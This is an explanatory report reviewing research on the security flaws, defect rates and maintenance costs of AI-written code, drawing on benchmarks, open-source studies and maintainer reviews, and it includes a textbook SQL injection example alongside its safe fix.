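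A company wouldn't have to audit every project. If a quarter of its projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits. The company would need far more audits to tell whether understanding is improving. With 17, it would expect about four failures at a rate of 25% and about two at half that rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

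Bodkin and colleagues discuss several objections. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may be reluctant to fail anyone, so the researchers would prefer the company not to choose its own auditors. Developers might cram before the meeting, so they get little notice. Companies might blame individuals for gaps that come from pressure to work faster, so the proposal bars them from punishing anyone for a failed audit. That may be hard to enforce, since a manager will know whose project held up a release.

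Some would also object that people don't need to understand the code if AI reviewers check it well enough. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this to be safe. Models have improved rapidly on Yang and colleagues' test, which makes the objection stronger than it was a year ago. But even the best model failed to find more than a third of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

A bigger limitation for judging how well people check is that someone can understand a program and still overlook a bug in it. In another of the fictional examples, an engineer passes by explaining what was done, even though the analysis was flawed. An audit could show that a team lacks the understanding to find errors, but planting errors would better test whether it finds them.

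Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month trial with at least 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. They acknowledge that if every team passed, the trial couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. One way to find out would be to include a few developers who had never worked on the project, since they should fail.

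## Security flaws in AI-assisted code

Reverts, like corrections, depend on someone noticing that the code is wrong. People often miss security flaws because insecure code usually does everything the user asked for, and the problem appears only when an attacker looks for it. Researchers measure security by inspecting or attacking the code themselves, so their results don't depend on how carefully users check.

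Suppose customers of an online shop can look up an order by typing in the secret code from their receipt. A coding agent might fetch the order with this line of Python:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = '" + code + "'")
```

This puts whatever the customer types straight into a command to the database. If the customer types K7Q2, the page shows the right order. But if an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the order code early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. It then returns every order whose code is x or for which 1 equals 1, which means all of them. Programmers call this attack *SQL injection*, after SQL, the language of the command. A safe version sends the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never treats the text as instructions:

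```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = ?", (code,))
```

A developer who tries the page with a few real order codes will see no difference between the two versions.

### Early experiments with AI assistants

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. To test it, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs for *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), each stopping where an obvious continuation could create a particular flaw, such as SQL injection. Copilot's suggestions produced 1,689 complete programs, and about 40% of them contained the flaw.

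The 40% figure covers suggestions in places chosen for their risk, not all AI-written code. Another study, cited in *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), scanned Copilot's answers to ordinary programming exercises and found certain weaknesses in only around 2%. On the other hand, Pearce and colleagues looked for just one flaw in each program and decided unclear cases in Copilot's favor. They also didn't check whether the programs worked.

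*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the experiment with a newer Copilot. The share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

People can reject or repair a bad suggestion, so the finished code could be safer than these rates imply. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks that were easy to solve insecurely. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant were less likely to write secure code. The difference was clearest on a task about encrypting text, where about half of those with the assistant wrote insecure code, compared with two of the 14 without it.

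The paper's best-known result is less certain. The paper reports that 36% of people with the assistant wrote a database command open to SQL injection, compared with 7% (one person) of those without it. But its breakdown of the answers puts the second figure at 21% (three people), in which case the difference could easily be due to chance. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance about one time in 18.

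On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. One participant asked the assistant for code to sign messages and got an answer that worked except for a missing line. The participant added the line, wrote some tests, saw them pass and submitted the code, which was still insecure. A correction log would record that this participant had checked the assistant's work and fixed a mistake.

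Perry and colleagues also compared people's final answers with the assistant's suggestions and found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. Better programmers probably edit more and write safer code, so this doesn't prove that the edits made the answers secure. But with an assistant like this one, a fall in edits would have been a bad sign for security.

Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory-handling mistakes are common and dangerous. Half of the students, chosen at random, got AI suggestions. These students had fewer severe flaws per line of code on average, and a statistical test ruled out an increase of more than 10%. Some later papers mistakenly report that the assistant caused 10% more flaws. The assisted students had slightly more severe flaws per function that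 compiled, 2.21 compared with 2.09. In their programs, 36% of the bugs came from accepted suggestions and 63% from code they had written themselves.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Perry and colleagues also included one task in C, the only task on which the assistant did no clear harm. Sandoval's students had two weeks instead of two hours, and tests to check their work against. Both experiments used assistants far weaker than today's agents, which write most of the code themselves, so the user's own skill does less to correct flaws.

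### Code that works but isn't secure

A test of security alone would reward broken code, because a program that doesn't run is hard to attack. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and secure code, recommends scoring security and function together for this reason. Several newer benchmarks do this by running one set of tests to check that the code works and another to check that it withstands attacks.

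In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write 392 backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) lists one set of results in which about 86% of all the backends worked and 56% both worked and withstood every attack, which means about a third of the working backends were vulnerable.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on existing projects. They looked for features that programmers had once written insecurely and later fixed. They then removed the code for each feature and asked an agent to write it again, without mentioning security. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 of these tasks. The best agent, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so nearly four in five of its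 working solutions were vulnerable.

These results don't show that agents write less secure code than people. The benchmark includes only tasks that the original programmers got wrong on their first attempt, so they would have scored zero. Everyday work isn't selected this way, so the share of vulnerable code there should be much lower.

Security companies have run similar tests on newer models. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks and includes an instruction for agents to follow security best practices. The table shows results for five Anthropic models running in Claude Code. The results for the last two come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, also published by Endor Labs. The first three columns of figures are shares of all scored tasks.

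| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 60.3% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 59.7% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

If a team gave 100 of these tasks to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Claude Fable 5.1, and sent back only the code that didn't work, it would send back 55 solutions from the old model and 13 from the new one. Corrections would fall by about three-quarters, and the team would be right to think that the model had become much better. But the team would also accept 50 vulnerable solutions instead of 39, because much of the old model's insecure code didn't work and was sent back.

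Whether security has improved as fast as function depends on the measure. From Sonnet 4 to Fable 5.1, the share of tasks with working code rose by 42 percentage points, and the share with working, secure code rose by 31. Security improved more in relative terms because it started so low. The share with working, secure code rose sixfold, while the share with working code roughly doubled. But the remaining failures matter more to someone who has to use the code. The share of tasks without working code fell by 77%, while the share without working, secure code fell by only a third.

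The improvement is recent. When Endor Labs launched its benchmark, it wrote that agents were "not getting better at writing safe code". By September, Haynes was reporting that the share of working code that was secure had risen from roughly 30% to 42% in one generation, based on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That comparison somewhat overstates the gain, since Claude Opus 5 had already reached 44%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached about 35% in March before GPT-5.6 Sol fell back to 30%. Still, all of these figures are well above Sonnet 4's 14%.

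Endor Labs sells security tools for AI-written code, so it benefits if customers worry about their agents. Its results may also depend on which coding tool the model runs in. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote working, secure code for 20.7% of tasks in the code editor Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Another difficulty is that models may have seen the original fixes during training. Endor Labs tries to detect remembered fixes and counts them as failures. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) shows that counting them as successes would raise Opus 5 from 32.4% to 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 41.3%. Counting them would also mean that a team using Fable 5.1 would see even fewer failures than the table suggests, since 93.9% of its code worked.

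### Why functional tests miss these flaws

Haynes's explanation is that tests describe what a program should do, and rarely what an attacker shouldn't be able to do. One of the tasks comes from Home Assistant, software for controlling devices in the home. The original code let people read the program's error log through a web address, as intended, but it didn't require a login, so anyone on the same network could read the log, which might contain sensitive data. A test that opened the address and looked for the log would still pass.

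Agents can also overlook security when they test their own work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running the model Kimi K3 that had to rebuild a feature for importing files. The agent wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code then passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it let an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program. More functional testing would only have confirmed that the feature worked.

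Their benchmark has 450 tasks in seven programming languages, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best of them, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. The researchers deliberately favoured difficult cases, with large projects and fixes that touched many lines, so this rate also shouldn't be applied to ordinary code. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was among the six and helped to write the tests, though it ranked in the middle.

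The results varied greatly by type of flaw. Agents produced working, secure code in 34% of attempts at tasks about memory safety, but in under 1% of attempts at tasks where the danger was revealing private information. Memory safety flaws can often be prevented with a simple check next to the code in question. But however well an agent codes, it can't know which customers may see which records unless it has been told. Human review is especially valuable here because a reviewer may know the policy. The reviewer still has to think about who might misuse the feature, and won't be led to do so by trying it out.

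Asking for secure code helps. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed. The share of code that worked, secure or not, hardly changed for any of the four. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier tests, security hints made agents' code safer but reduced the share that worked by 7 points, so newer models seem better at following such advice without breaking the code.

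A team could get much safer code from the same model by giving it better instructions, and the team's correction rate might not change. The code could likewise become much less safe if beginners who never mention security joined the team.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on C and C++ projects. Every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. This complicates the formula for escaped errors, which treats the agent's error rate as separate from how well people check. If reviewers miss a flaw, the agent may copy it later, which could raise its error rate even though the model hasn't changed.

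### Veracode's flat average

Veracode, another company that sells security tools, has tested over 100 models since 2023 and reports almost no progress on security. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models completed an average of 56% of tasks without introducing a known vulnerability, compared with 55% in its first report. Meanwhile, the share of code that is grammatically valid rose from about 50% in 2023 to over 95%, according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

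Writing grammatically valid code is much easier than writing code that works. A program that adds two numbers when it should multiply them is still valid, as is the database command open to SQL injection. Veracode's figures therefore show that security has improved more slowly than grammar, but they don't show whether it has also improved more slowly than function.

The average didn't stay flat just because it includes old models. They could have hidden an improvement, since if 100 old models averaged 55% and 11 new ones averaged 65%, the overall average would be only 56%. But of the 11 models that Veracode added in 2026, six scored between 50% and 53%, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 68%, so the 11 can't have averaged more than about 60%.

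Veracode found little progress while Endor Labs found a lot, partly because Endor Labs' largest gains came from models released later in 2026. Their tasks are also very different. Veracode asks a model to complete a single function, without mentioning security, and an automatic scanner checks for one of four weaknesses. Endor Labs asks agents to follow security best practices and lets them explore the whole project first.

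The choice of four weaknesses also has a large effect on the average:

| Weakness | Share of tasks completed securely |
|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser) | 15% |
| Log injection (an attacker inserts false entries in a program's log) | 12% |

These four figures average 49%, not 56%, so Veracode presumably weights them unequally or leaves out some results. Models usually avoid the first two weaknesses but rarely avoid the last two, so a model can't raise its score much without improving on the last two. Veracode explains that avoiding them requires tracing a user's input through the program. A scanner that looks at only one function may also raise false alarms for them, since another part of the program could make the input safe. The average is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI-written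 code attackers could exploit, but it is good evidence that models don't reliably protect against these four weaknesses unless asked.

### Vulnerabilities in merged code

Benchmarks leave out the people who might catch a flaw before the code goes into use. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that most studies of AI and security have examined suggestions or newly generated code. Studies of real projects show which flaws get past review, but researchers have to find those flaws first, usually with automatic scanners.

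*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined agents' security-related pull requests in open-source projects. The agents' patches often contained security flaws themselves, mostly of a few types, including injection and *path traversal*, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. Projects merged many of these patches anyway, while reviewers rejected others for minor issues. The reviewers did make corrections, but not always where corrections mattered most.

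*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for agents' "silent" pull requests, those that attracted no discussion. Of these, 98.5% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. Most changes to a program have little to do with security, so even fairly careless authors would be expected to produce a similar result. The study counted the net change, so a pull request that fixed one flaw and added another would look harmless. Whether a pull request added or removed vulnerabilities made no difference to its chance of being accepted, but so few did either that a moderate preference for safer code would be hard to detect.

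Neither result shows that the code was worse than it would have been without AI. People also accept insecure code from other sources. Perry and colleagues cite a study in which 15.4% of Android apps contained code that developers had copied from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those apps had vulnerabilities. A fair test would compare agents' changes with people's changes of the same kind in the same projects.

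Public vulnerability databases give each reported flaw a number and describe it and the affected versions, but they don't normally record who or what wrote the faulty line. To count how many known vulnerabilities AI tools caused, a researcher has to find each fix, see which lines it changed, trace those lines back to the change that introduced them, and look for a sign that an AI tool was involved, such as a note that some coding agents add to their commits.

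Tracing a flaw to AI-written code can go wrong at every step. The fix may touch lines that didn't cause the flaw, or the flaw may come from two changes that were each safe alone. A developer may have pasted code from a chatbot without saying so, or turned off the agent's notes. Even a note shows only that an agent took part, since the developer may have edited the faulty line or told the agent exactly what to write.

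The number of vulnerabilities traced to AI can therefore rise even if AI causes no more of them. Suppose AI tools cause 400 vulnerabilities every year. If a quarter of the changes behind them carry a note, researchers would find 100. If three-quarters carried a note the next year, they would find 300. The count should be treated as a minimum, and researchers can learn little from its trend unless they also know how the use of these notes has changed.

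### When more checking finds more flaws

The number of software vulnerabilities in public databases has been rising while AI has been writing more code. This may be because people are finding more flaws, not because the code is getting worse. Yang and colleagues' test showed that AI reviewers have become much better at finding bugs.

Recorded vulnerabilities can rise because people find more flaws, just as corrections can fall because people check less. The number recorded depends on how many flaws exist and what share of them people find and report. Suppose the world's software contains a million unknown flaws. If researchers find 5% of them in a year, they record 50,000. If AI lets them find 10% instead, they record 100,000, although the code is no worse. The software would even become safer if its developers fixed those flaws.

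A company could make the same mistake with its own code. If it gave its developers a good AI security scanner, the number of known flaws would jump in the first month. A manager who treated that number as a measure of quality would blame the developers or their coding agent and might be tempted to turn off the scanner.

More searching probably isn't the only cause of the rise in recorded vulnerabilities. AI also produces much more code, which would contain more flaws even if each line were as safe as before. The age of the flaws would help separate these explanations, because a coding agent can't have caused a flaw in code from 2015. If most of the newly recorded flaws were that old, more searching would explain most of the increase. If most were in recent code, researchers would still have to check whether people had searched new code more thoroughly.

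If attackers exploit a constant share of recorded flaws, the number they exploit grows with the total. At 1%, for example, it would double from 500 to 1,000 as the total rose from 50,000 to 100,000. The share should fall if the additional flaws are obscure ones that attackers ignore. But attackers, too, can use AI to search for flaws, and a public record shows them where to look in any software that its owners haven't yet updated.

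## Defects and maintenance costs after AI-written code is merged

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a test script for Intel's depth cameras in which GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The script crashed, and a maintainer fixed it three weeks later. A count of bug fixes would have missed the fault until then, but *static analysis*, in which a program checks code without running it, can flag an undefined name immediately.

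Ways of measuring merged code differ in whether someone has to notice a fault, and in how long the fault takes to show up:

| Measure | Does someone have to notice the fault? | When it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings and complexity scores | No | Immediately |
| Time that another developer needs to extend the code | No | At the next change |
| Fresh review by a project's maintainers | Yes, but they are looking for faults | At the review |
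| Later edits to the code | Partly, because many edits have other purposes | Days to months |
| Bug fixes and reverts | Yes | Days to months, or never |

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied how open-source projects changed after adopting the AI code editor Cursor. It compared 806 projects whose files included Cursor settings with 1,380 projects that had no such settings, matched by programming language and recent activity. It treated the date the settings first appeared as the date of adoption.

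| Monthly measure | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | Yes |
| Lines added | +28.6% | No |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | No |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | No |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | Yes |

Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month. This gain in speed was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

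The complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow. Both this score and the count of warnings are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as the project grows. A project that grows by 30% will have about 30% more warnings even if the new code is as good as the old.

He et al. think this explains much of the increase in warnings. They also ran a second analysis of how each project's size and warnings changed from month to month. In that analysis, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. This doesn't settle the matter, because the first analysis also adjusted for the number of lines, and it is unclear why the results differ so much. The second analysis also takes the previous month's level as given, so small monthly effects could still add up.

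The researchers estimate from their model that complexity would have had to at least triple to cancel the gain in speed. Since it rose far less, they suspect that many developers got frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where Cursor's users wrote at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor was the cause.

Developers in the matched projects may have used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study doesn't compare AI code with purely human code. It also covers the models and tools of mid-2024 to mid-2025, which were much weaker than today's.

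### How long flagged problems last

Liu and colleagues studied individual commits rather than whole projects. They collected 302,579 commits in which an AI tool had left a trace, from 6,299 open-source projects, and ran static analysis on the code just before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem.

Most of the 484,366 problems were minor. *Code smells*, such as unused variables, made up 89.3%. They make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6.0% were likely bugs, and the rest were security issues.

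The likely bugs came from 1,650 commits, or about one in 180. Those commits averaged 17.5 likely bugs each, probably because one missing definition can trigger many warnings. The number of problems is therefore higher than the number of mistakes.

The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more bugs and security issues than they removed. The method somewhat favours the AI tools, because added problems counted only if they were on a changed line, while removed problems counted wherever they were.

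Liu and colleagues then checked whether each problem was still in the latest version of the project:

| Age of the problem | Number | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

Nearly four-fifths of the newest problems were already gone, and the oldest were about as likely to remain as the newest. If developers worked through these problems steadily, fewer of the old ones should remain, so perhaps they fix most problems quickly or not at all. But the older problems also came from earlier models and partly from different projects, so the age groups may not be comparable.

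Some of the quick repairs probably happened before the code was merged, because the data include commits on side branches. In one project, Claude wrote code that silently ignored any failure to load a file. A developer fixed it within hours, in a commit whose title mentions comments from an AI reviewer. Some serious problems lasted longer. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin added a call with an undefined variable that made a function crash, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

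A problem can also disappear without anyone having noticed it, for example when someone deletes or rewrites the file. In a manual check of 99 problems, the software had correctly judged whether each one was still there about 85% of the time.

Liu and colleagues didn't compare these commits with human ones, so their results can't show whether problems are more common or last longer in AI code than in human code. The results do cover fairly recent tools, since about half the commits were less than three months old when the study ended in early 2026.

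### How soon people change agents' code

If agents' code were much worse than people's, developers would probably have to change it sooner. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) checked whether newly added lines were still unchanged up to three weeks later. Human commits kept all their lines unchanged more often than commits from any of the five agents studied, though the differences were small.

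The study looked at the first commit in each pull request, so some of the changes may have been corrections made during review. Requiring every line to survive also penalises large commits. If each line has an independent 1% chance of being changed, a 20-line commit has an 82% chance of surviving intact, but a 100-line commit has only a 37% chance. Agents would therefore do worse on this measure if they made larger commits, even if each line was just as good.

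*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found a more favourable result for agents. The study followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests for at least five months, and compared agents' code with human code in the same projects. At any given time, developers were about 17% less likely to change an agent's line than a human one. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code was about as likely to change as human code.

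The 17% figure depends on giving every pull request the same weight. When the researchers gave every line the same weight instead, they found no clear difference between agents and people. The two methods can give very different results. In the researchers' example, one human pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone soon reformats, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody changes. About 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests contain changed lines.

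In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers analysed the data in 88 ways. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, almost no analysis showed developers changing the agents' code sooner than human-written code. For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses showed this when they treated each line as separate evidence, but only three did once they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. Randomly shuffling the "agent" and "human" labels produced about as many such results.

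All of that code dates from 2025. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 projects until May 2026, so its data include newer models. Developers changed or deleted agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written lines, but changed them to fix defects at a rate about 49% higher.

This is the most worrying of these results, because a defect fix is better evidence of a fault than an ordinary edit. But Xia and Miller had to use rules and a language model to infer the purpose of each change. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for defect fixes depended on how they classified the changes. A simple keyword search can mistake a commit for work on authentication because it finds "auth" in the "Co-authored-by" note that an AI tool adds. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up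 similar shares of the changes to agents' code (35.6%) and human code (32.5%).

Even a perfect count of changed lines would be hard to interpret. A line may stay the same because it works or because nobody has looked at it. Rahman and colleagues predicted which files containing agents' code would change, and their predictions were better when based on the files' size and recent history than on the code itself. Whether code stays unchanged may therefore depend more on how active that part of the project is than on how good the code is.

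People made most of the later changes to code written by agents, whichever method the researchers used. A count of corrections during coding sessions would leave out all of these changes.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

According to *Not All Agents Are Equal*, projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human pull requests. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, so this result, too, is about older models.

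A low revert rate may partly reflect checking done before a pull request exists. Codex users normally look at the result before opening one, so they can discard the worst attempts. People may do the same with their own code, but they lose less by discarding an agent's failed attempt. Reverts also depend on someone noticing the fault, and this applies equally to the roughly flat revert rate at the company that doubled its output.

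*Follow-up fixes*, later pull requests that repair an earlier one, have the same weakness, but they can be used to test whether code that attracts few comments is better. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compared agents' merged pull requests that later needed a fix with those that didn't. Across all projects, the two groups had received almost the same amount of review. Within a project, however, a pull request with ten times as many review items, such as comments, had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix.

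This gives some support to the idea that fewer corrections mean better code, at least when comparing pull requests in the same project. Reviewers seem to comment more on troublesome code, and their comments don't remove all the trouble. People may also watch some changes more closely than others, and so find more faults in them both before and after the merge. The comparison also doesn't show what happens if reviewers become less careful with everything.

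### Developers who inherit AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) avoided these problems by timing new developers as they worked on the code. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned 75 new developers to extend either the AI-assisted or the unassisted programs, without using AI themselves.

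| Average result in the second phase | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (median) | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Code quality score (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Share of code covered by tests (median) | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

Borg and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, and so no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to extend. But they had hoped for 128 developers in this phase, and with 75 they could reliably detect only fairly large effects. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for developers extending AI-assisted code. A 38-minute slowdown would be more than a fifth of the time the other group took.

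The times are also imprecise. About half of the participants took breaks, so the researchers often relied on people's own estimates of how long they had worked.

Developers in the first phase mostly worked the way they preferred, and those who used AI were more often beginners in Java. Their inexperience would tend to make the AI-assisted code look worse, so it can't easily explain why the researchers found no penalty.

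There were some signs of added complexity. Of the developers who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made at least one complicated method worse, compared with 31% of the others. But they were also more likely to remove such a method, 20% compared with 9%. These groups are small, and the overall quality score hardly differed. (The score comes from CodeScene, where the lead researcher works.)

The researchers sent only programs that passed acceptance tests to the next phase, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often AI introduces bugs. It also covers just one round of changes to a small program. The first-phase developers used the assistants available in late 2024, mainly Copilot and ChatGPT, before coding agents became common.

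These results are compatible with the Cursor study. Borg and colleagues gave everyone the same feature to build, while the Cursor projects could grow as fast as their developers liked. AI-assisted code may be about as easy to work with as other code, but projects could still become harder to maintain because they contain more code.

### Patches that pass tests but that maintainers would reject

A team could merge every change that passes its tests and record almost no corrections. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how many of those changes a more careful team might send back. The researchers took agents' solutions to real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that grades solutions by running tests. They paid four maintainers from three of the original projects to review 296 solutions as they would any other pull request.

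The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human solutions that the projects had merged, without being told which solutions were human and which were AI. They accepted only 68% of the human ones. Reviewers often disagree, so METR treated 68% as the best that an agent could reasonably achieve. If the maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's solutions, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged their work than when the automatic grader did.

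Maintainers rejected some solutions over style or the project's own conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. METR also tried a more lenient rule, which counted a solution as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. The results were very similar, so fussiness about the final details doesn't explain the gap.

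The automatic grader can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from a pull request often check for one particular solution and may reject others that work. To check for this, METR had maintainers review some solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers would have accepted a failed solution for only one problem. In this sample, the tests were much more likely to pass code that maintainers didn't want than to reject code they would have accepted.

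This is a useful check on acceptance because maintainers who knew the projects judged human and AI solutions to the same problems. They could still miss faults, but they were hired to look for them and could earn a bonus for good reviews. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents because they had only one attempt, while the human solutions had already been through review. However, METR told the maintainers not to reject a solution for lacking tests, which helped the agents.

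The five models date from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers' reviews showed that the models improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many solutions went from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 then improved on quality. A fall in corrections over that period would therefore partly reflect better code, even if the reviewers were strict.

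METR estimated that the models' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the code than when the automatic grader did. If that is right, a team that relied on tests would have overestimated how fast its agent was improving. But the estimate is very uncertain. When only the best model at each date is included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.
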